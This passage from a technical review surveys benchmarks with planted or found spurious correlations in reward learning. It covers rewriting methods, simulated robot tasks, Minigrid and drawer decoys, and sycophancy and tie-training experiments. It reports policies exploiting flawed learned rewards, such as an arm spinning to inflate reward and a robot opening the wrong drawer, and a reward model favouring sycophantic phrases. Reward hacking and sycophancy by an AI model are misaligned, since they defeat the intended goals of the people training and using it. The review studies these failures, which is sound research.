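1. Have a language model reverse the attribute in each text and leave everything else alone.
2. Have it reverse the attribute again in the rewritten text.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
4. Average the differences.

To see why the error cancels, let a₁ and a₀ be the reward with and without the attribute, leaving aside features that the rewriter may alter by accident, such as spelling. Let g be the reward from those features. For a text that starts with the attribute,

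original − first rewrite = a₁ − a₀ + g(original) − g(first rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = a₁ − a₀ + g(second rewrite) − g(first rewrite).

In the first line, the last two terms differ whenever the rewriter tidies the text. In the second line, they cancel on average if the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward does not depend on the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions, but they do not claim that real rewriters always meet them.

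Length could violate the first assumption, because a rewriter may add examples when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. If the examples raise the reward model's score by 0.3 points, RATE will attribute those points to length. The meaning of "length" therefore depends partly on the instruction given to the rewriter.

Reber and colleagues ran three tests with correlations they had induced:

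- They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. The opening letter should not affect the reward. As the share of misspelt words rose, the simple comparison and the single rewrite found an increasingly negative effect, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.
- They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and selected reviews so that the share of positive ones that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The simple comparison changed greatly. Both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single rewrite drifted.
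- They made helpful answers increasingly complex in a dataset with human ratings. The true effect of helpfulness was unknown but should have stayed constant. It did so approximately under both rewriting methods and rose in the simple comparison.

The first test gives the clearest evidence for rewriting twice, but it favors the method because GPT-4o corrects nearly all typing errors whichever way it rewrites the text. In the other two tests, most of the improvement came from the first rewrite.

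On widely used reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. They have no ground truth to check this against, and their conclusion concerns changes in length made by GPT-4o.

### Whether the text matches its label

Both approaches work only if the language model follows the builder's instructions. Toker and colleagues had 13 people check generated texts for the assigned concept values. The readers found 94.2% of the values overall but only 84.7% in the personal statements, perhaps because GPT-4o avoids some socially sensitive details. If an assigned change in race doesn't appear in the text, the model being tested cannot respond to it, and the benchmark will understate that model's sensitivity to race.

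Language models fail more often when they have to express unusual combinations of attribute values. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write text from values sampled from a model of patient monitoring. On the first attempt, it expressed all the values correctly for 82% of typical combinations and 18% of atypical ones. Discarding the failures would therefore bias the data toward typical combinations.

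Suppose a builder wants quality and length to be independent, with equal numbers of long good, long poor, short good and short poor answers. Suppose also that the generator succeeds 82% of the time when quality and length agree and 18% when they conflict. If the builder keeps only the successes, the correlation between quality and length will be 0.64 instead of 0. Cheng and colleagues extract the values from each text, tell the generator what it got wrong and let it try again. After ten attempts the success rates were 99% and 88%, which would reduce the correlation in the example to about 0.06. They also log the remaining failures so users can see which combinations are under-represented.

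*VoirDire* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rewrite can go wrong. The rewriter may accidentally change the quality the benchmark is meant to hold fixed, which makes the label wrong, or it may alter an irrelevant feature other than the intended one, which adds a second spurious feature. The first error is common enough to matter, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

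Using another language model to check the rewrites is risky because it may miss changes of meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of meaning in each of 80 texts, such as a change in how often something happens. Four judge models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also been rewritten. Giving them a short checklist of the text's commitments reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

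Reber and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards of the original texts with those of the double rewrites, which should match if the rewriter changed only the attribute. In their data, the rewards differed. This check misses accidental changes that the second rewrite reverses, such as examples added when a text is lengthened and removed when it is shortened. These are the changes that RATE cannot cancel, so a builder also needs to measure other features directly, separately for each direction of rewriting.

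*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a reward model favours a behaviour only if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers the reward. If the rewriter also polished every answer, both scores would tend to rise, and the explanation would fail the second test. Of the explanations the paper's best system proposed for one reward model, 65% passed the first test, 59% passed the second, and 48% passed both.

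An attribute may also make no sense for some texts. GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes, first to make it positive and then to make it negative, and the final version was a question about making the clothes "annoyingly the same size".

### Traces of the generator

Language models leave recognisable traces in their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a text. It was 97.1% accurate, and the traces persisted after another model had rewritten or translated the text. If one model writes a benchmark's good answers and another writes the poor ones, a reward model can score well by detecting which model wrote each answer, much as sorting variables by variance once recovered causal graphs.

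Pairing an original with its rewrite also fails to isolate one attribute, because the rewriter can change others. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that after language models rewrote texts, classifiers were more likely to infer that the author was older and had stronger moral concerns. In RATE, both texts in a pair are rewrites, so a shift of this kind cancels out if it is uniform.

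Using a single generator removes differences in authorship, but the generator may still express each value of the attribute with a stock phrase. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' realism check can help detect this. They train a simple word-count classifier to recover the hidden variable from the text and suggest comparing its accuracy with that of similar classifiers on real documents. Accuracy near 99% would mean that the variable is too easy to recover. On their GPT-2 text, accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%. A builder could also train a classifier on features that should be irrelevant, such as punctuation, or test the reward model on text from a different generator. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows how to adjust for features that accompany the attribute by using the generator's internal representation of each text, if the builder has access to it.

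These checks don't address the choice of attribute. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, warn that researchers who simulate treatments and outcomes from real texts may unintentionally choose attributes that they know their own method will recover. For example, a method designed to remove length bias will look good on a benchmark in which length is the only planted attribute. The most successful estimator in Wood-Doughty and colleagues' comparison used code that the three of them had released in 2018, and Toker and colleagues proposed the method in the second row of their table. This doesn't show that either design was biased. To avoid the risk, Keith, Jensen and O'Connor propose a contest like the 2016 competition, with text as the confounder.

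## Simulated control tasks with a known reward function

A program can compute the true reward for a simulated robot's behaviour, but not for a chatbot's answer, however carefully a builder has rewritten that answer. The simulator records every position, speed and force, and a formula turns them into a reward. The same formula can label the training comparisons and later grade the behaviour that the learned reward produces. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used such simulators for the first systematic study of how rewards learned from preferences go wrong.

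### Three robot tasks

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator came with a reward formula, the simplest being Reacher's:

reward = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the action)².

The study then followed five steps:

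1. Train an expert policy on the true reward by reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state.
2. Record trajectories while replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the expert's actions with random ones, which gives behaviour of every quality.
3. Compare all pairs of trajectories and mark the one with the higher total true reward as preferred.
4. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, here a small neural network that scores each moment of a trajectory and adds up the scores.
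5. Train a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, then grade it with the true one.

The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons from only 324 trajectories. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward |
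|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

A policy can fail because its reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning did not find the behaviour that the reward favours. The learned-reward scores distinguish the two. If optimisation had failed, the learned reward would have scored the good policy above the bad one. In all three tasks it scored the bad policy higher, so optimisation had worked. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the reward model trained on the largest dataset instead scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained with that reward model at 191. The learned reward was therefore roughly right, and optimisation had failed.

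More data did not reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true score fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### Signed distance and a spinning arm

The Feeding robot learned a reward that was nearly correct wherever it had data. The true reward contains −|d|, where d is the spoon's position minus the mouth's, measured from the front of the head to the back. In front of the face, d is negative and equals −|d|, so a model that rewards d is correct there. Almost all the recorded trajectories approached from the front. Ten centimetres past the mouth, however, the correct value is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the trained robot pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

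In the Reacher training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This caused little error on the recorded trajectories, where speeds were moderate. Reinforcement learning then produced a policy that spun the arm extremely fast, which made the speed term large despite its small weight. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked a folded arm that was spinning above both.

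The test set could not expose either error, because its trajectories came from the same noisy experts as the training set.

### Distances between reward functions

To compare a learned reward directly with the true one, Tien and colleagues used Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It has two steps. The first removes "shaping", a bonus for moving to a state with a higher value on some scale and a matching charge for moving back. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, apart from one that depends on the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

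D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71 and opposite rewards 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by being optimised for the learned reward. The proof requires the chosen transitions to include those the optimised policies make, a requirement that data from noisy experts fail to meet.

Tien and colleagues therefore measured the learned reward's distance from the true reward twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on the states visited during reinforcement learning.

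| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, exact labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the reward model that looked better on the training data was worse outside it. The larger network's distance of 0.707 corresponds to a correlation of zero, although its correlation with the true reward was about 0.91 on the training data. These figures contain some error. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out, in a 2022 analysis, that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

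### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues varied five conditions, starting with distractors, which are inputs that the true formula does not use. Removing all of them from Reacher greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the distance itself. The term "distractor" is also imprecise, because Reacher's joint angles determine where the fingertip is and so do affect the reward, but only through a distance that the reward model already receives.

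Larger networks gave no consistent benefit. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew.

Two kinds of imperfect labelling led to far worse policies than perfect labels did, even though test accuracy was at least as high. One simulated user chose between trajectories with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, but mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. Another skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

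Hiding a cause of the reward also hurt performance. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the two configurations must have differed.) A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward model needed to observe the food. In this case the problem did show up in the EPIC distance on the training data, which was 0.684 compared with 0.165 when the food was visible.

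Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with exact labels, no distractors and every relevant input. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The inputs were sufficient to determine this, but the network did not learn the rule. Adding an input recording whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

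Two remedies also failed. The researchers penalised the policy for leaving the training distribution, using a classifier that distinguished old states from new ones, but the policy learned to exploit the classifier too. They also added fresh comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds, but its behaviour remained poor.

### Correlations found, not planted

These correlations arose from how an expert feeds a person or moves an arm, and nobody chose their strength. The researchers identified them afterwards from plots and from the reward model's sensitivity to each input. This partly answers the objection that a simulator contains only the sources of error its builder thought of. Few builders would have deliberately included a confusion between signed and absolute distance, which is not strictly a spurious feature because distance does determine the reward. The tasks are still not fully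 realistic, since an expert whose actions are replaced at random does not behave much like a person or a half-trained robot, and a formula rather than people produced all the labels.

The drawback is a loss of experimental control. The study cannot show how strong the link between speed and reward must be before an arm starts to spin, because it never decoupled the two while holding everything else fixed. It also doesn't separate the effect of a misleading correlation from that of missing data. The Feeding error might disappear if the data included a few trajectories that passed behind the head, which would make it a problem of overlap.

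### Confusing Minigrid

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark with deliberately added misleading cues. In its six tasks, an agent moves around a small grid. "Offline" means that the reward model learns from a fixed set of trajectories before any policy is trained on its rewards.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Still water predicts success on trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, but the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. The other three tasks have a correlation of known strength that holds in 90% of training layouts and disappears at test time. Depending on the task, the goal is in one particular place, the correct door is in the upper wall, or the key is yellow. The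 failure resembles goal misgeneralisation, as when agents in the game CoinRun learn to run right because the coin was always on the right, except that here the learned reward itself is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also limited low-scoring trajectories to 10% of the data, reasoning that real failures are expensive and therefore rare in records. This leaves the reward model with few counterexamples.

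IMPEC keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It selects the trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, collects enough comparisons to place it in the list, and infers the remaining comparisons. For example, a trajectory placed third must be worse than the first two and better than everything below it. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with standard deviations.

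| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (water) | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles (water) | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position (goal's place) | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Go to Door (door's wall) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Fetch (key's colour) | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |

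The standard deviations are large because runs either learned the task or optimised the false cue, so the failure rate is more informative than the average. In a further test of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times (p = 0.08), which weakly suggests that IMPEC fails less often. Every method did badly on Go to Door, which may just be a hard task. Running it without the planted cue would show whether it is.

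Chen and colleagues also report that the ordinary method needed ten times as much data as IMPEC to become equally consistent. This compares 1,500 labelled pairs with IMPEC's initial 150. IMPEC used another 150 queries for ranking, so its labeller answered 300 questions in total, a fifth as many as the ordinary method required.

### A perfect correlation, reversed

Later benchmarks have tightened the control. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, placed a large and a small cube in front of a robot that should handle the larger one. In training the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and in the reversed test the colours were swapped. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave these accuracies:

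| Task | Numerical input: original / swapped | Camera images: original / swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% / 54% | 83% / 17% |
| Push | 100% / 99% | 100% / 61% |
| Place | 100% / 83% | 98% / 46% |
| Pull | 100% / 87% | 100% / 5% |

The planted correlation was perfect in every row, yet accuracy after the swap ranged from 5% to 99%. When the data cannot separate two features, the result depends on which is easier for the network to use. Colour is probably easier to read from an image than size. Reporting only the strength of a benchmark's correlation therefore leaves out much of what determines how far accuracy falls.

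Hwang and colleagues' remedy is to add a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits the model's representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the preference and the remainder to be equal for both trajectories. With images and joint training on all four tasks, accuracy after the swap was 96% to 100%. Joint training without reasons gave 53% to 87%. On every task, this was better than separate training, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the competing methods.

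A program generated the reasons, and they name the true cause, so the experiment measures how much correct explanations help, not how often people would give them. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on Pick with numerical input was 78%, compared with 54% for the ordinary model. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) learns rewards from demonstrations instead of preferences. It uses a language model to decide which parts of the scene an instruction makes irrelevant, and penalises the learned reward for depending on them.

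### Decoys for large reward models

Robotics developers now also use large pretrained reward models that judge camera images against a written instruction. A benchmark builder cannot add a correlation to these models' training data, but can design a task that lets a policy exploit one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and left the upper one slightly open as a decoy. They trained one policy on the reward model Robometer and, as a control, another on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

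Robometer training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. The control raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen an improvement from Robometer training. The reward model also looked accurate, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

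Luo and colleagues explain the rise by a rule that gentle optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average reward exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both should become more common. They then used the rule to predict how often a robot would stack the wrong cube in three layouts of a block-stacking task. In the layout where they expected this failure to increase, it rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two it fell from 18% to zero. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for the control.

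Their repair edits the scene, much as a text benchmark edits an answer. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. With this change, wrong-cube stacks fell to zero in the flagged stacking layout, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

### Human labels and a planner

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested a learned reward without reinforcement learning. Their robot imitates recorded demonstrations, samples 256 variations of its next moves and favours those that the learned reward scores highly. One author compared 300 pairs of drawer-opening clips without seeing the true reward, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs not called ties. The reward model's held-out accuracy was 97%. Under a strong search for high scores, the robot opened the drawer in none of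 20 runs. Imitation alone succeeded in all ten runs, as did the same search with the true reward.

The ties seem to have been part of the problem. When a program ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, including the 55 that the person could not separate, the robot opened the drawer in six of ten runs. Without those 55 pairs, it never opened the drawer, but dropping 55 random pairs did not do the same harm. A planner needs close comparisons because its candidate moves differ only slightly. Another reward model, trained on 500 simulated labels, had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards.

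Bakshi and Bose got their best improvement by using half of those 500 labels for trajectories the planner had produced, which raised the true return from 504 to 834. Tien and colleagues had tried much the same thing without success. One possible reason for the difference is that the planner only searches near the imitated behaviour, so 250 labels can cover most of the states it reaches, while a policy trained for a million steps can keep finding states that nobody has labelled.

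## Preference datasets with planted correlations

Researchers who plant correlations in language data have no simulator to compute the true reward, so they need another source of ground truth. Some compute the labels from the answers' existing ratings. Others take pairs in which one answer is known to be right and add a misleading cue. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers chose the confounder themselves, and in most they also gave the method being tested a record of where the confounder occurs.

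### Two kinds of quality that rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated answers for truthfulness, instruction-following and two other qualities. They defined the true reward as

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

and labelled the answer with the higher r as the winner, breaking ties at random. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. Within a pair, one answer leads the other by some amount in truthfulness and by some amount in instruction-following, and the selection fixed the correlation between these two leads. The reward model was a small network that read each text as a numerical summary produced by the language model Llama 3. It never received the ratings.

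The reversed test contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on like data | Accuracy on the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The reversed test is harder even for the model trained without the correlation. When the two ratings favour different answers, they partly cancel, so the winner leads by less. If both ratings vary equally, the typical lead in r is about 28% smaller on the reversed test than on uncorrelated pairs. The fairest measure of the damage is therefore the 6.7-point drop down the last column, not the 9.8-point gap across the bottom row.

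Only pairs in which the ratings disagree give much information about their relative weights. If the differences in ratings between the two answers follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up 50% of the data at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. In these pairs, the answer that follows instructions better usually wins, because a lead in truthfulness has to be more than three times as large as the lead in instruction-following to outweigh it. A reward model that measured instruction-following accurately would therefore do well on the reversed test even if it gave no weight to truthfulness, while one that responded only to general quality would score about 50%.

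Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to a shortage of informative pairs, which a larger sample would fix, but that may be only part of the explanation. The labels contain no noise apart from the ties, yet accuracy never reaches 70%, so the network probably estimates the two qualities imperfectly. If so, truthfulness helps predict instruction-following, just as length helped predict quality in the effort example, and more data would not remove the excess weight on truthfulness.

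The strength of the planted correlation is realistic. Truthfulness and instruction-following ratings have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback, so the third row of the table is close to ordinary conditions. The label formula is less plausible because its weights are arbitrary, it ignores two of the four ratings, and it is more consistent than any human labeller. Truthfulness also affects the reward here, so the experiment tests whether a reward model can weigh two causes correctly, not whether it can ignore a spurious feature.

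### A labeller's aim as a confounder

The second experiment has a confounder in the strict sense, the labeller's aim. It uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In one part of the dataset, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful. Their aim therefore determined both the type of prompt and the standard of judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a judgement of helpfulness on a provocative prompt. This let them set ρ, the share of training examples in which the aim matched the prompt type, anywhere from 0.5 (no confounding) to 1 (the original data).

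They compared three reward models, all of which received the labeller's aim:

- a single network that took the aim as one more input
- a network that turned the text into a shared set of features, followed by a separate output, or head, for each aim
- the same two-headed network with an adversary, a further network that tried to guess the aim from the shared features while the main network learned to prevent it.

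The adversary is meant to remove information about the prompt type, which the models were not given. The table shows accuracy on mismatched test examples.

| ρ in training | Single network | Two heads | Two heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model's accuracy on matched examples rose from 66.3% to 68.4% as ρ increased from 0.5 to 1. A developer with only matched examples to test on would have concluded that the more confounded training set was better.

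The adversary helps most at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9, where a few mismatched examples remain to learn from. At ρ = 1 there are none, and all three models fail. The helpfulness head then has no training labels for dangerous requests, where the more helpful answer may well be the more harmful one. Removing the prompt type from the shared features does not supply the missing labels. Without overlap, the head's predictions on these prompts are extrapolations that depend on its architecture.

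The remedy here used information about what each labeller was trying to achieve, which real preference data rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from past behaviour. Hwang and colleagues showed with their coloured cubes how much such explanations can help when they identify the true cause.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies records of people choosing between language models. Its semi-synthetic test on summaries replaces the judged rewards with a known formula, and an unrecorded trait of the user affects the reward. With probability β, that trait also affects which model the user picks. The test varies only β and the amounts of observational and experimental data, so any change in which method performs best must come from one of these.

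### A stock phrase and a penalty

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a cue with no value. In each prompt, a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and admits to being unsure. Each prompt has one right reply and one wrong reply. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the right reply with probability 80%, and otherwise in front of the wrong one. They describe the result as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts.

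Their remedy aims for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the reward should stay the same when the phrase is added or removed and nothing else changes. Testing this directly requires pairs of replies that differ only in the phrase, which RATE approximates by rewriting. Wang and colleagues instead rely on a statistical consequence of invariance, that scores should have the same distribution for replies with and without the phrase. They add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss that grows with the distance between the two distributions. For a feature with many values, such as length, they sort the replies into bins and compare every pair of bins.

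The unconditional version of the penalty compares all replies that contain the phrase with all replies that don't. The conditional version makes this comparison separately among winners and among losers. The researchers trained a language model on each reward model, drew 50 replies to every test prompt, and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 replies contained the phrase. This share was 92.7% with no penalty, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

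The planted correlation may explain why the conditional version did better. Suppose a perfect reward model scores right replies 1 and wrong ones 0. In the training data, 80% of replies with the phrase are right, so they average 0.8, while replies without it average 0.2. The unconditional penalty therefore penalizes the perfect model. The conditional penalty does not, because preferred replies all score 1 and rejected replies all score 0, with or without the phrase.

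The measure makes the improvement hard to interpret. If every reply had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the three results would correspond to chances of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. The language model trained with the best penalty might therefore still use the phrase in almost every reply, or it might have dropped the phrase on most prompts and kept it on a fifth of them. The average rate per reply would show which is true. The experiment is also a poor test of sycophancy, because the user's suggestion is always correct and so agreeing with it is accurate.

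In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted correlations by filtering reviews. In the Yelp data, for example, they kept a positive review only if it mentioned food. The "prompt" was a review to classify, and the two "answers" were the words "positive" and "negative", so the task was ordinary sentiment classification in the format of preference data. The bias score below measures how far mentioning a concept shifts the language model's predictions, with 0 meaning no shift. Each cell gives the average size of the bias over three concepts, then the accuracy on reviews that mention them.

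| Reviews | No penalty | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 / 70% | 3.8 / 98% | 0.6 / 99% |
| IMDB films | 18.2 / 74% | 11.7 / 88% | 6.2 / 58% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 / 67% | 2.3 / 65% | 1.8 / 82% |

On the film reviews, the conditional penalty produced the lowest bias, but accuracy was not far above chance. A model that guessed at random would have no bias, so a bias score means little without the accuracy score.

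Both versions of the penalty require knowing whether the unwanted feature is present in each training example, so the results show how well the penalty removes a known feature. Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to length and to demographic discrimination in existing data, where nobody knows the true strength of the correlation.

### Separating the wanted features from the unwanted

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume a text is generated from two groups of hidden variables, one that depends on a spurious feature and one that does not. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from it. An extra term in the loss makes some of the numbers independent of the spurious feature, and the reward model takes only those numbers as input.

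They prove that under certain conditions this recovers the non-spurious variables, up to a reversible transformation. In a fully simulated test using a random causal graph with neural networks as its equations, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83 (1 is perfect).

The text datasets adapt the two planted biases of Wang and colleagues. The sycophancy data include users who suggest wrong answers, which is an improvement. In training, a sycophantic phrase preceded the right reply 80% of the time when the user was right, and the wrong reply 20% of the time when the user was wrong. In the test sets, the 80% was lowered in steps to 10%. In the concept data, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test sets weakened and then reversed this link. The table gives the lowest accuracy each reward model reached on any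 test set.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from replacing the original text embedding with the autoencoder's, and only a small part from separating the variables. When Ng and colleagues gave the reward model all the autoencoder's numbers, including the spurious ones, its worst accuracy on the concept data was 55%, compared with 31% for ordinary training. Discarding the spurious numbers added five points and reduced the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.15.

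The proof also fits the planted data badly. It assumes that the variables to keep are independent of the spurious feature, but the planting makes correctness depend on the phrase. If the two kinds of user are equally common, 80% of the replies that contain the phrase are correct. Strictly, the guarantee therefore does not cover correctness, which is what the reward model needs. The unconditional penalty has the same problem.

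In all of these experiments, the researchers specify which feature is spurious. Ng and colleagues also prove a result for the case when nobody knows which feature that is, using several labellers who each care about different things. The method would keep whatever influences all of them. This requires that no spurious feature influences every labeller. If they all preferred long answers, the method would treat length as part of quality. Ng and colleagues did not test this version.

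*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a language model to list the causes of answer quality, such as factual accuracy. A language model then improves or degrades answers on one of these at a time, which produces pairs with a known winner. To discourage reliance on other features, the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is useful for that question, so a reward model that still prefers the longer one incurs a loss. The method needs no list of spurious features, but it depends on the language model's list of causes being right.

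### Training on ties

Ties are also the basis of a remedy for reliance on spurious features in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability before training as the answer's implicit reward. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the reliance arises. In their account, a spurious feature can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a feature that matters. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more data from it does not help. As in the effort example, though, more data would help if the model observed the real causes exactly and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

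The remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, and to label each answer the winner half the time. If m is the difference in implicit reward between the tied answers, the push towards treating them alike is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 when the model already rewards both equally and 0.76 when m is 2. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose the ties with the largest differences in implicit reward.

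One experiment used a small Llama model and two planted correlations. In one task, the model recommends one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depends on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, rise with the hotel's value in training and fall with it in the reversed test. In the other task, the safer of two answers always wins, and it usually contains more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92.1% for selected ties and 74.6% for randomly chosen ones. On the emoji test, it was 68.4% and 59.3%.

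The random term in the hotel formula may make the task more instructive than it looks. If the seven fields track a hotel's whole value, including the random term, they carry information about that term that price, distance and stars do not. Using the fields would then give the best predictions of the training labels, and a model would keep using them even with more data.

Moya and colleagues built the ties by replacing the seven fields or deleting the emojis, so they had to know which features were spurious and how to change them without affecting quality. With real text, someone must judge whether two answers are equally good. Participants in the discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the first paper, agreed that this limits the method. Ties chosen by careful inspection can reduce a model's reliance on what looks good only at a glance,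 but they cannot correct errors that people still make when they inspect carefully.

### When the model being trained supplies the correlation

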